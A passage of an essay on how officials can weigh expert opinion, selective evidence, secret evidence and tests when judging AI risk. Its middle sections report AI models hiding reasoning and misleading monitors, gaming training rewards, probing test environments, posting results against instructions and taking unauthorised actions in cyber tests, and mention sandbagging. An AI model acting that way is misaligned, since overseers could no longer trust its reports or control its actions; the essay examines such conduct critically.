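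In an experiment described in RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at future work if the consultation went well. The experts then scored the same files from real cases. The researchers discarded the scores of four experts who suspected a trick.

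The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous than the other group did. The largest effect size was d = 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. At that gap, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

The effect was clearest on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which is scored out of 40. Prosecution experts averaged about three points more than defence experts in each of the three main cases. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29%. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. On the other tool, the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases. The checklist requires more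 personal judgement than the Static-99R, such as whether an offender is "glib", which leaves more room for bias.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether one side or both moved away from the scores they would otherwise have given. Not every expert was biased, but a short talk and a modest fee were enough to shift the average scores. The experts did not recognise this bias in themselves. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

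Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, but in real cases experts and clients choose each other, which can add to the bias. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. Another 42 would take no such cases. Virologists who distrust AI companies may likewise refuse to advise them, which would leave the companies with advisers friendlier to them than the profession as a whole.

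The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) points out that a client can also look for an outlier, an expert whose honest opinion happens to suit the case. This can matter more than the bias that Murrie and colleagues measured. Suppose that experts' honest scores follow a normal distribution, and each side consults three experts but calls only the most helpful one. Selection alone will then put the two who testify about 1.7 standard deviations apart on average, twice the largest gap in the experiment.

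An AI company can mislead an official by consulting several virologists and quoting only the least worried. The official should therefore ask how many experts the company approached and what the others thought. If the company can't or won't answer, the official has one opinion and doesn't know how many it was chosen from.

Experts can also favour a client by choosing which true figures to report. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey in which defence evaluators were more likely to favour reporting how many offenders commit new crimes within five years, while prosecution evaluators preferred the ten-year figure, which must be at least as high. An AI evaluator can similarly choose to report how often a model succeeds on its first attempt or how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

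Telling experts to consider both sides systematically may not help much. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case. Some had to fill in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. The side that had supposedly hired them made no significant difference to how credible they found the child's statement. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on the evidence against the statement, whether or not they used the matrix.

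It is probably better if experts don't know who wants which answer. An official could send a virologist some laboratory advice to assess without saying which model wrote it, who is asking, or whether a release depends on the answer. Narrow questions should also help, since the bias was smaller when experts used the less subjective tool.

People who create a test may favour it too. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) reports that three tools for predicting reoffending looked more accurate in studies by their creators (a correlation of 0.37 with reoffending) than in studies by independent researchers (0.28). The tools worked in both sets of studies, but the creators' studies exaggerated how well. Someone other than a benchmark's creators should therefore check how well its scores predict what people can do in a laboratory.

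### Choosing the evidence

A sponsor can mislead an official using only genuine results from competent scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this mathematically. In the model, scientists repeatedly test a new treatment whose success rate they don't know. It is slightly better than the established treatment, which succeeds half the time. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist also sends the policy makers results, but only those that make the new treatment look worse.

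Suppose the new treatment works for 60% of patients, and a sponsor who wants to discredit it can afford to test 200 people. The sponsor could run one large trial or 20 small ones.

| | 20 trials of 10 people | One trial of 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given trial shows a success rate below half | 16.6% | 0.17% |
| Expected number of such trials | 3.3 | 0.0017 |
| Chance of having at least one to publicise | 97% | 0.17% |

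With small trials, the sponsor can expect about three unfavourable results to publicise and can leave the other 17 unpublished. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. Every published trial is real, and the sponsor ran them all properly.

The effect on a careful reader can be dramatic. Say an official knows that the treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. A trial in which $x$ of $n$ patients recover multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by

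$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{2x-n}$$

Three trials with 4, 4 and 3 recoveries out of 10 multiply the odds by $1.5^{-8}$, or about 1/26, so an official who reasons correctly from them should now give the treatment only a 4% chance of being the better one. If the official had seen all 20 trials, with a typical total of 120 recoveries out of 200, the same correct reasoning would give odds of about 11 million to one in its favour.

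A sponsor may not need to run any trials. In what Weatherall and colleagues call selective sharing, the propagandist passes on only those results from independent scientists that happen to support the wrong conclusion. This is cheaper than running trials, and readers can't dismiss the results as industry science. In many of their simulations, the scientists reached the right answer while the policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Adding more scientists often made this worse, because they produced more flukes for the propagandist to share while each policy maker still listened to the same number of scientists.

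Tobacco companies used both methods. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of six American companies agreed to counter this research with other research. The following year, their new research committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It also funded Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, but it helped the companies argue that something other than smoking was to blame.

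A model can't prove that these methods delayed regulation, since smoking's popularity and the money the companies gave to politicians could also explain the delay. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical evidence for that claim. The model shows that the methods could have worked even on policy makers who correctly weighed all the evidence they saw.

The same thing can happen without a propagandist. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one result for each side to be fair. The policy makers still reach the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picks results at random or reports them all. If most of the evidence points one way, an article that quotes one worried biologist and one calm one can have this effect.

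Uplift trials are easy to misuse in this way because success is rare and most trials are small. Suppose an AI system really doubled beginners' success rate in the laboratory, from 6.6% to 13.2%. In a trial with 20 people in each group, those with AI would do no better than the others about a third of the time. With 350 in each group, this would happen in about one trial in 500. A company that ran six small trials could expect about two to show no benefit.

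If an official receives a few small studies that all agree, the official should ask for a list of every study the company started, including those it stopped or did not publish. Registering a trial publicly before it begins, as was done for the Active Site trial, makes such a list possible. Weatherall and colleagues also recommend listening to more scientists and paying for fewer, larger studies.

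### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

When a sponsor shares selected studies, readers can at least check those studies. Companies and governments sometimes share no evidence and ask for trust, saying that experts have seen the evidence but publishing it would be dangerous. This can be a good reason, because an attacker could use a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more deadly, or the details of an unfixed software flaw.

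Critics object that outsiders can't tell a frightening result from a weak one if both stay secret, and that the people asking for trust also decide what to withhold. When OpenAI stopped a model's release over safety concerns in September 2026, several academics welcomed the decision but could not assess the danger. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

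The claim that a model is too dangerous to release has a mixed history. In 2019, OpenAI said this about GPT-2 and held back the full version. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

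In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic therefore gave up less than it might seem. But this time the claim about the model's abilities held up, since the UK AI Security Institute later watched Mythos complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network.

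That institute's work shows one way to check secret evidence without publishing it. Reviewers with security clearance can examine it and publish their conclusion. Like other outside evaluators, they need to be independent of the company, and they should see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Otherwise, the claim that experts have seen the evidence may mean only that a few people friendly to the company saw selected parts of it.

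Companies can also publish test results that would not help anyone make a virus, such as the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and how people with only the internet did. Some other details can be published later. A company can describe a software flaw once most users have installed the fix, so an official can ask for a publication date. But a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, and officials will have to rely on cleared reviewers.

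If a company refuses all of these options, the official should give its claim little more weight than an unsupported opinion from the same people, even when secrecy explains why the evidence is missing.

### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of the two companies considered some unreleased models too powerful to release safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

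Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly described two main concerns. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, which can teach a model to cheat or get around its safeguards. Some internal models also reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company denied the claims in its reported reply.

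It is understandable that the sources are unnamed. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024). But readers cannot check the sources' jobs, what they saw firsthand or what they have got wrong before. Two dozen people are also a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. If several sources heard about the same incident from the same colleague, their accounts of it should count as one.

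Some of the report's claims have support elsewhere. Named employees of the companies have said publicly that they are worried. There is also good evidence that AI models sometimes break out of their limits. According to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), OpenAI described in July how an internal model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment. It then posted its results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions were to send them over the company's chat system. Anthropic reported in October that its models had exploited software flaws and submitted real online forms, with limited effects.

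Those accounts come from the companies, but the UK AI Security Institute has documented 19 unauthorised actions by their models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These findings make the account from Mills' sources more plausible, although they don't give a rate and neither model is one of the unreleased ones she wrote about.

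The claim about deception is harder to assess. A transcript could show that a model's explanation was false, but someone would still have to judge whether the model gave it to satisfy a monitor. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His remark is on the record and unflattering to his company, but too vague to confirm any particular incident.

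Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. This claim is by far the easiest to settle, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

Within a day, several other outlets had covered the report and politicians had called for action, all relying on the same two dozen sources. In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, the propagandist was more effective when policy makers counted a result again each time they heard it. An official who has read five articles about the unreleased models should therefore check whether any of the reporters found their own source.

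The Axios report is a good reason to demand access for cleared reviewers, who could ask specific questions about how the models misled their monitors and how often. It is too weak to show that the models can never be released, a conclusion that even its sources did not all share.

### Warnings from people with something to gain

AI companies have long warned about their own products, and critics say they exaggerate the danger to gain an advantage. Daily Sabah describes two versions of this charge. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. The academic Gary Marcus thinks the companies' talk of slowing down sounds like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before they sell shares.

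The timing gives Marcus's charge some support, because both companies announced in early June 2026 that they had filed for stock-market listings, and they repeated their ideas for slowing down that same month. But plans to sell shares in 2026 are a poor explanation for OpenAI's call in 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities.

Some of those giving warnings have left their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He said senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *What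 if they're right?* (2025).

This is good evidence that the people concerned are sincere, but they could still be wrong. They may also have been worried before they joined. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI. It probably attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, just as the defence in capital cases attracts psychologists who oppose the death penalty. Agreement among its staff is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had no view when they started.

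When an AI company warns that its model is dangerous, an official can ask how likely the company would be to give the same warning if the model were safe. Suppose the company would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. An official who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous would then raise that estimate only to 60% after a warning. If the company would cancel a profitable release 40% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it weren't, a cancellation would raise the same estimate to about 89%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why actions that lose a company money deserve more weight than its statements, and why even a biased warning is some evidence of danger.

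The official has to check that the action cost the company a significant amount. Shelving a finished model while competitors release theirs is expensive, but holding back a version that the company never planned to sell costs little. Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Companies routinely list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this may not be the admission against interest that it appears to be.

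The companies also have conflicting incentives. They have to convince investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Statements that serve neither purpose are the most credible, because the companies have little apparent reason to invent them. For example, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

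People who play down the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, has called the fears a distraction. Nvidia would lose a great deal of money if its customers stopped training models. That doesn't make Huang wrong, and Anthropic's interest in regulation doesn't make its warnings false.

### Fame from another field

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose history Weatherall and colleagues draw on, argue that the most effective propagandists in the tobacco campaign and later ones were prestigious scientists, often from other fields. Frederick Seitz, for example, was a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research and later became a prominent critic of climate science. He was an excellent physicist, but that did not qualify him to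 judge medical research or climate science.

Such people are what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassers, but here a sponsor also benefits from the trespass. The sponsor needs someone the public respects, and a layperson may not notice that the person earned that respect for something else. Reporters make this easier to miss when they introduce a speaker by a prize or a former post.

An official can test for borrowed authority by ignoring an expert's titles and asking what work they have done on the question. If a company's report on biological risk relies on a famous computer scientist, the official should ask whether any virologist reached the same conclusion. If none did, the scientist's fame may be obscuring a lack of relevant expertise.

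### Distrusting everyone

It would also be a mistake for an official who has learned all these tricks to trust no expert at all, because the official would still have to decide about the model and would know less. Others can also deliberately encourage blanket distrust.

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, explains how trust in experts can be manipulated or misplaced. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear certain relevant voices, perhaps only because their friends all read the same things, while people in an echo chamber may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. The two need different remedies because showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber if its members have been told to expect such evidence and to see it as part of a plot.

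Both sides of the argument about AI could form echo chambers, in which new evidence can no longer change people's minds. Someone who believes that AI companies invent dangers to sell their products may read each new warning as more marketing, including one from a researcher who resigned. To someone who believes that the companies hide every danger and have bought off the evaluators, a reassuring test result is only more evidence of a cover-up.

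Nguyen is concerned with echo chambers, groups that discredit people simply because they don't belong and that make agreement with the group's core beliefs a condition of belonging. A group can distrust outsiders without being an echo chamber. Doctors, for example, had good reason to distrust the tobacco industry's research committee, and they could give that reason to anyone who asked. One warning sign of an echo chamber is that critics lose credibility as soon as they disagree, before anyone has looked at their argument.

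Caution that is sensible for each person can lead to a similar result. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources split a community into camps that never came to agree. If each camp discounts the other's evidence because the other seems wrong, neither can learn that it is mistaken.

Nguyen doesn't think facts alone will get someone out of an echo chamber, because the person has no reason to trust whoever supplies them. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading white nationalist family and was expected to take over the movement. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Friday dinners. Over many months Black came to trust Stevenson, then reconsidered his beliefs and eventually renounced the movement publicly.

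Officials rarely have much time, but they can start with a claim that doesn't require much trust. An official who thinks Anthropic exaggerates could choose a security engineer to watch a model attack a test network. One who thinks evaluators are beholden to the companies could ask a university virologist to re-mark a sample of a benchmark's answers. Before either check, the official should write down which result would change their mind, because it is easy to find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards.

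## Deciding when experts, consensus and tests disagree

An official who asks how much AI helps novices make viruses can get three different answers. Virologists who forecast the results of the Active Site laboratory trial expected 40% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published too early to include the trial, calls the evidence mixed. The official has to decide how much weight to give each source and how to act on the remaining doubt.

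### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what laypeople should do with their own reasons once an expert has given a judgement. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that the expert's judgement should replace them. On this view, an official who thinks a virologist is more likely to be right about a model should accept the virologist's answer and not weigh their own reasons against it. The official can still use those reasons on other questions.

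*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) argues that experts are advisers whose testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Lackey's model is the jury, which often hears opposing experts and has to reach a verdict based on all the evidence. Jurors would serve little purpose if expert testimony replaced their other reasons.

The main argument for replacement comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and an official 60%. Whenever the official overrules the expert, they are relying on the less accurate person's judgment. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict the colour of a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of the flashes, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$).

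Raz's argument assumes that no other relevant information is available, and a test of the model is exactly that. Say the expert who is right 80% of the time calls a model safe, while a test that is right 90% of the time indicates that it is dangerous. If the official started at 50% and the two sources make their errors independently, the odds that the model is dangerous are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25$$

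or about 69%. An official who let the expert's word replace everything else would put the chance at 20%.

Lackey also points out that an official who must not weigh reasons has no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other. Tests make this problem worse, because a well-made test might be an authority too. Zagzebski counts even instruments such as thermometers as authorities, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*. An official who relied entirely on one virologist would also have had no reason to collect other evidence, and would have very little to go on if the virologist turned out to be unreliable.

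In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower kind of replacement. A competent expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict counts it twice. Suppose a virologist knows that OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on a written test and still thinks that novices would fail in the laboratory. An official who then raises the virologist's estimate because of o3's score counts that score twice. But Grundmann's argument does not apply to evidence that the expert may not have seen. A virologist who gave an opinion in spring 2025 could not have considered the results of a trial that ended that August.

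Lackey's view fits better when tests exist, as long as the official heeds Grundmann's warning. The official can ask each expert which test results they have seen, show them any they have missed, and ask the question again. If an expert's answer does not change, the official should ask why.

Lackey is less convincing about how to choose an adviser. She suggests that laypeople can judge who explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded, even if they can't tell who is right. Those are good qualities in an adviser, but an expert can have all of them and still be wrong. Her example of an oncologist is more useful. The oncologist tells a patient that he has cancer without having seen the scans, relying only on a colleague's brief word. The diagnosis is correct, but she couldn't answer any questions about it. An official should likewise ask whether an expert has used the model or is repeating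 what a colleague said.

An official also shouldn't reject a finding just because it sounds absurd. Grundmann imagines a rope tied tightly round the equator and then lengthened by 12 metres. The rope would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess that it would still lie almost on the ground. Novices with the best AI models of 2025 finished no more often than novices without them, which may sound just as absurd.

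### Separating an expert's opinion from the evidence

Medical guideline panels often have to combine studies with the views of experienced doctors. In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman say that experts' experience can be useful for this, but that panels need procedures to stop people from confusing opinion with evidence.

KevinMD's *Clinical practice guidelines have problems but they're not broken* (2019) illustrates the difference between evidence and opinion with a surgeon who has operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it. That outcome is evidence, while the surgeon's claim that "prostatectomy is effective" is an opinion. The opinion may rest on those patients, but it also assumes that some of them would have died without surgery, which the surgeon's count can't show. Schünemann and colleagues advise panels to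 collect such observations systematically and appraise them by the same methods as published research.

A virologist might say that a chatbot could never teach a beginner to grow cells. The official should ask what the virologist has seen, because without observations the claim is only an opinion. The virologist may have trained 30 students last year and found that after a month only two could keep cells alive without help. Because those students had no chatbot, the official can doubt the virologist's conclusion and still use the count.

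The rule also applies to people who run tests. In one trial, four of 77 people with AI finished the core tasks. That result is evidence, but the claim that "AI doesn't help novices" is an opinion about it, and assumes that the trial was large enough to detect any help and that later models are no better.

Some guideline panels have counted expert agreement as strong evidence. In early 2020, *A rapid advice guideline for the diagnosis and treatment* of the new coronavirus treated evidence as high quality if more than 70% of the frontline clinicians at a meeting agreed on it. The panel had little other evidence, but a vote shows only how many clinicians believed something, not how well any of them had observed it. Officials make the same mistake when they treat a survey of AI experts as a measurement of what a model can do.

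Ignoring expert opinion would be just as wrong. *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation*, a review of guidelines on screening for scoliosis, notes that experts may be the main or only source when evidence is indirect or unpublished. Much of the evidence on AI is. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, argue that even guidelines based on good studies require consensus, because someone must judge whether the benefits are worth the harms. Just as two doctors can agree that a course of chemotherapy adds a few weeks of life but disagree about whether to recommend it, two officials can accept every figure from a trial of an AI model but disagree about whether to release it.

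### What four successes among 77 people rule out

An official can compare a forecast with a trial by asking how probable the trial's result would have been if the forecast were right. If each of 77 people has a chance $p$ of finishing, independently of the others, the probability that exactly four finish is proportional to $p^4(1-p)^{73}$. To compare a true rate of 7% with one of 27%, the median forecast of all 77 forecasters, the official divides one by the other:

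$$\frac{0.07^4 \times 0.93^{73}}{0.27^4 \times 0.73^{73}} \approx 215{,}000$$

The result therefore supports 7% about 215,000 times as strongly as 27%. The table gives the same comparison for other rates.

| True success rate with AI | Chance of exactly 4 successes in 77 | How many times better the result supports 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 7% | 16% | 1 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| 13% | 1.5% | 11 |
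| 16% (superforecasters' median) | 0.26% | 62 |
| 27% (median of all forecasters) | 1 in 1.3 million | 215,000 |
| 40% (virologists' median) | 1 in 450 billion | 74 billion |

A success rate of 7% represents the view that AI made no difference, because it is close to the 6.6% that people achieved with the internet alone. A rate of 10% would mean that AI raised success by about half. An official who thought these two rates equally likely before the trial should now see a 72% chance that the rate is 7% and a 28% chance that it is 10%, which is still a lot of doubt. But an official who had thought a rate of 27% was 100 times as likely as 7% should now consider 7% about 2,000 times as likely as 27%.

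The trial thus refutes the forecast of 27% but leaves modest uplift quite possible. The forecasters may still have been reasonable, because a median is only the middle of what a person thinks possible. Someone who answered 27% may also have seen a one in ten chance of a rate below 8%, and would then have been much less surprised by the result than the table suggests.

Other results from the trial are a reason not to rule out modest uplift. Hong and colleagues counted 25 of the 153 participants as failures because they dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the remaining 128, 79.7% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than one that includes all participants, because the people who stayed in the AI group may differ from those who stayed in the other group. But a determined attacker would probably be more like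 the people who stayed.

The calculation applies only to the models of mid-2025. The participants' transcripts show that people with AI got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to assemble DNA, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They first requested materials sooner than the other group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A model that made fewer of these errors could help more, and an official can find out fairly cheaply whether a new model still makes them. If it doesn't, the trial's success rate is a poor guide to what people could do with the new model.

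The trial may also have understated what the same models could do outside it. The essay for METR notes that participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, and that other people can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. It says such trials are perhaps "first among equals" and advises policymakers to look at the other evidence too.

### Asking experts in advance what would change their estimate

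After a surprising result, experts can nearly always explain why it matters less than it seems. To avoid this, an official can ask them beforehand for conditional forecasts, which state what they would conclude from each possible result.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the Active Site trial had produced various results, and to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a five-fold uplift. It was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

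In these answers, risk rises more slowly than novices' success, which makes sense because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and attacks by trained scientists would not depend on what novices can do. Suppose that part of the risk is proportional to novices' success and the rest does not change. For a five-fold uplift to raise the total from 0.3% to 0.7%, the novices' part must be about a third of the original risk ($0.2 + 5 \times 0.1 = 0.7$). An official could ask an expert who gives these figures whether they believe that novices account for a third of the current risk.

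An expert's present estimate should also equal the average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose an expert now says 0.3%, and would say 0.7% after a five-fold uplift and 0.2% after any other result. Those figures imply a 20% chance of the five-fold uplift, because $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.3$. If the same expert calls such an uplift nearly impossible, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the official can ask which before anyone pays for a trial.

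The answers also show whether a trial is worth running. If an expert would estimate 0.3% whatever the result, the trial can't change that expert's mind. If that is true of all the experts, the official should spend the money on something else. In Parry and colleagues' survey, every group of forecasters gave higher estimates for higher success rates, so they thought the trial measured something relevant.

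After the forecasters learned the trial's actual result, the middle half of their estimates covered a much narrower range than before. The result may have reduced their disagreement, but they had also seen each other's forecasts by then, and people often move towards the group for that reason alone. The organisers could have separated the two effects by showing half of the forecasters only the trial result.

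Forecasters expected only slow change after that. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If a new trial found 25%, an official would know at once that the experts had badly underestimated the pace of progress, and would already have the experts' estimate of what this meant for the risk.

### Acting before the doubt is gone

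An official often has to act before the experts agree. A standard rule is to take a precaution if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the precaution. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the rule needs one more term:

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the harm, $r$ is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the cost. Dividing $C$ by $r \times L$ gives the probability above which the precaution is worthwhile. The table shows this threshold for three responses to a model that might cause a $1 trillion epidemic. The costs of the responses are invented.

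| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users for misuse | $10 million | 10% | 0.01% |
| Add strong safeguards | $100 million | 50% | 0.02% |
| Cancel the release | $10 billion | 100% | 1% |

Suppose three experts put the probability at 0.005%, 0.05% and 0.5%. They disagree by a factor of 100, but two of the estimates justify safeguards and none justifies cancelling the release. The mean, about 0.19%, leads to the same decision, so the official can act without settling who is right. If the estimates were 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the experts would disagree much less, but their estimates would fall on both sides of the 1% line, so the official would need to find out more.

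Each row compares a response with doing nothing. Once the company has added safeguards, cancelling the release would remove only the remaining half of the risk, at an extra cost of $9.9 billion. Cancelling would then be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded about 2%.

The rule's result depends heavily on the size of the loss. Anterola and colleagues note that new laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For a loss of $1 billion, the safeguards in the table would be worth their cost only if the probability exceeded 20%. But if $L$ includes the end of civilisation, the rule would justify almost any precaution, even at a probability too small to estimate. The official should therefore work through a few specific scenarios instead of using the worst imaginable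 loss.

An official also needs to know whether a decision can be undone. With a model that anyone can download, the official has one chance to apply the rule and should allow for abilities that users may discover in the following years.

In principle, AI companies could publish the figures they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The policies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of giving a probability and a severity. Many also say that the company "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". Because such rules contain no numbers, outsiders cannot check whether a company followed them.

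### When developers cannot rule out a danger

Several developers followed a different rule in 2025. They added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under this rule, a company takes the precaution unless someone shows that the danger is small, and nobody has to estimate a probability.

When a precaution is cheap and the possible loss is very large, the two rules usually lead to the same decision. With the figures above, safeguards are worthwhile at any probability over 0.02%, and no existing test could show that the probability is lower than that. A company that can't rule out the danger is therefore right to add them. The 2025 decisions were of this kind, since the companies still released the models. OpenAI made a similarly cautious choice in October 2026 when it kept its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6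 in the "High" category.

The rules lead to different decisions when the precaution is expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a release altogether. That may well have been right, but being unable to rule out harm would not be enough to justify it, because companies cannot rule out harm from many of the models they do release. An official would also need to estimate how likely the harm was.

Critics object that a "cannot rule out" rule can never be satisfied, because no trial of any size could bring the upper limit on the true success rate to zero. Even if none of the 77 people with AI had finished the Active Site tasks, the 95% upper limit would have been 3.8%. A trial would need about 300 people with AI and no successes to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. The developer would have replaced the model before the larger trial was finished.

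In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, show how demanding the rule can become. They argue that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only under certain assumptions, and that regulators should make developers state and justify them. These assumptions are that the evaluators have thought of every important route to harm, that nobody can cause the harm with a model that fails the test, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, which may be hard if the model deliberately underperforms.

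They want development to stop if a developer can't justify these assumptions, and they say many of them can't be justified at present. These claims imply that developers of high-risk systems should stop now, whatever their test results. Someone who already favours a halt will accept this, but to anyone else the tests seem to have no part in the decision.

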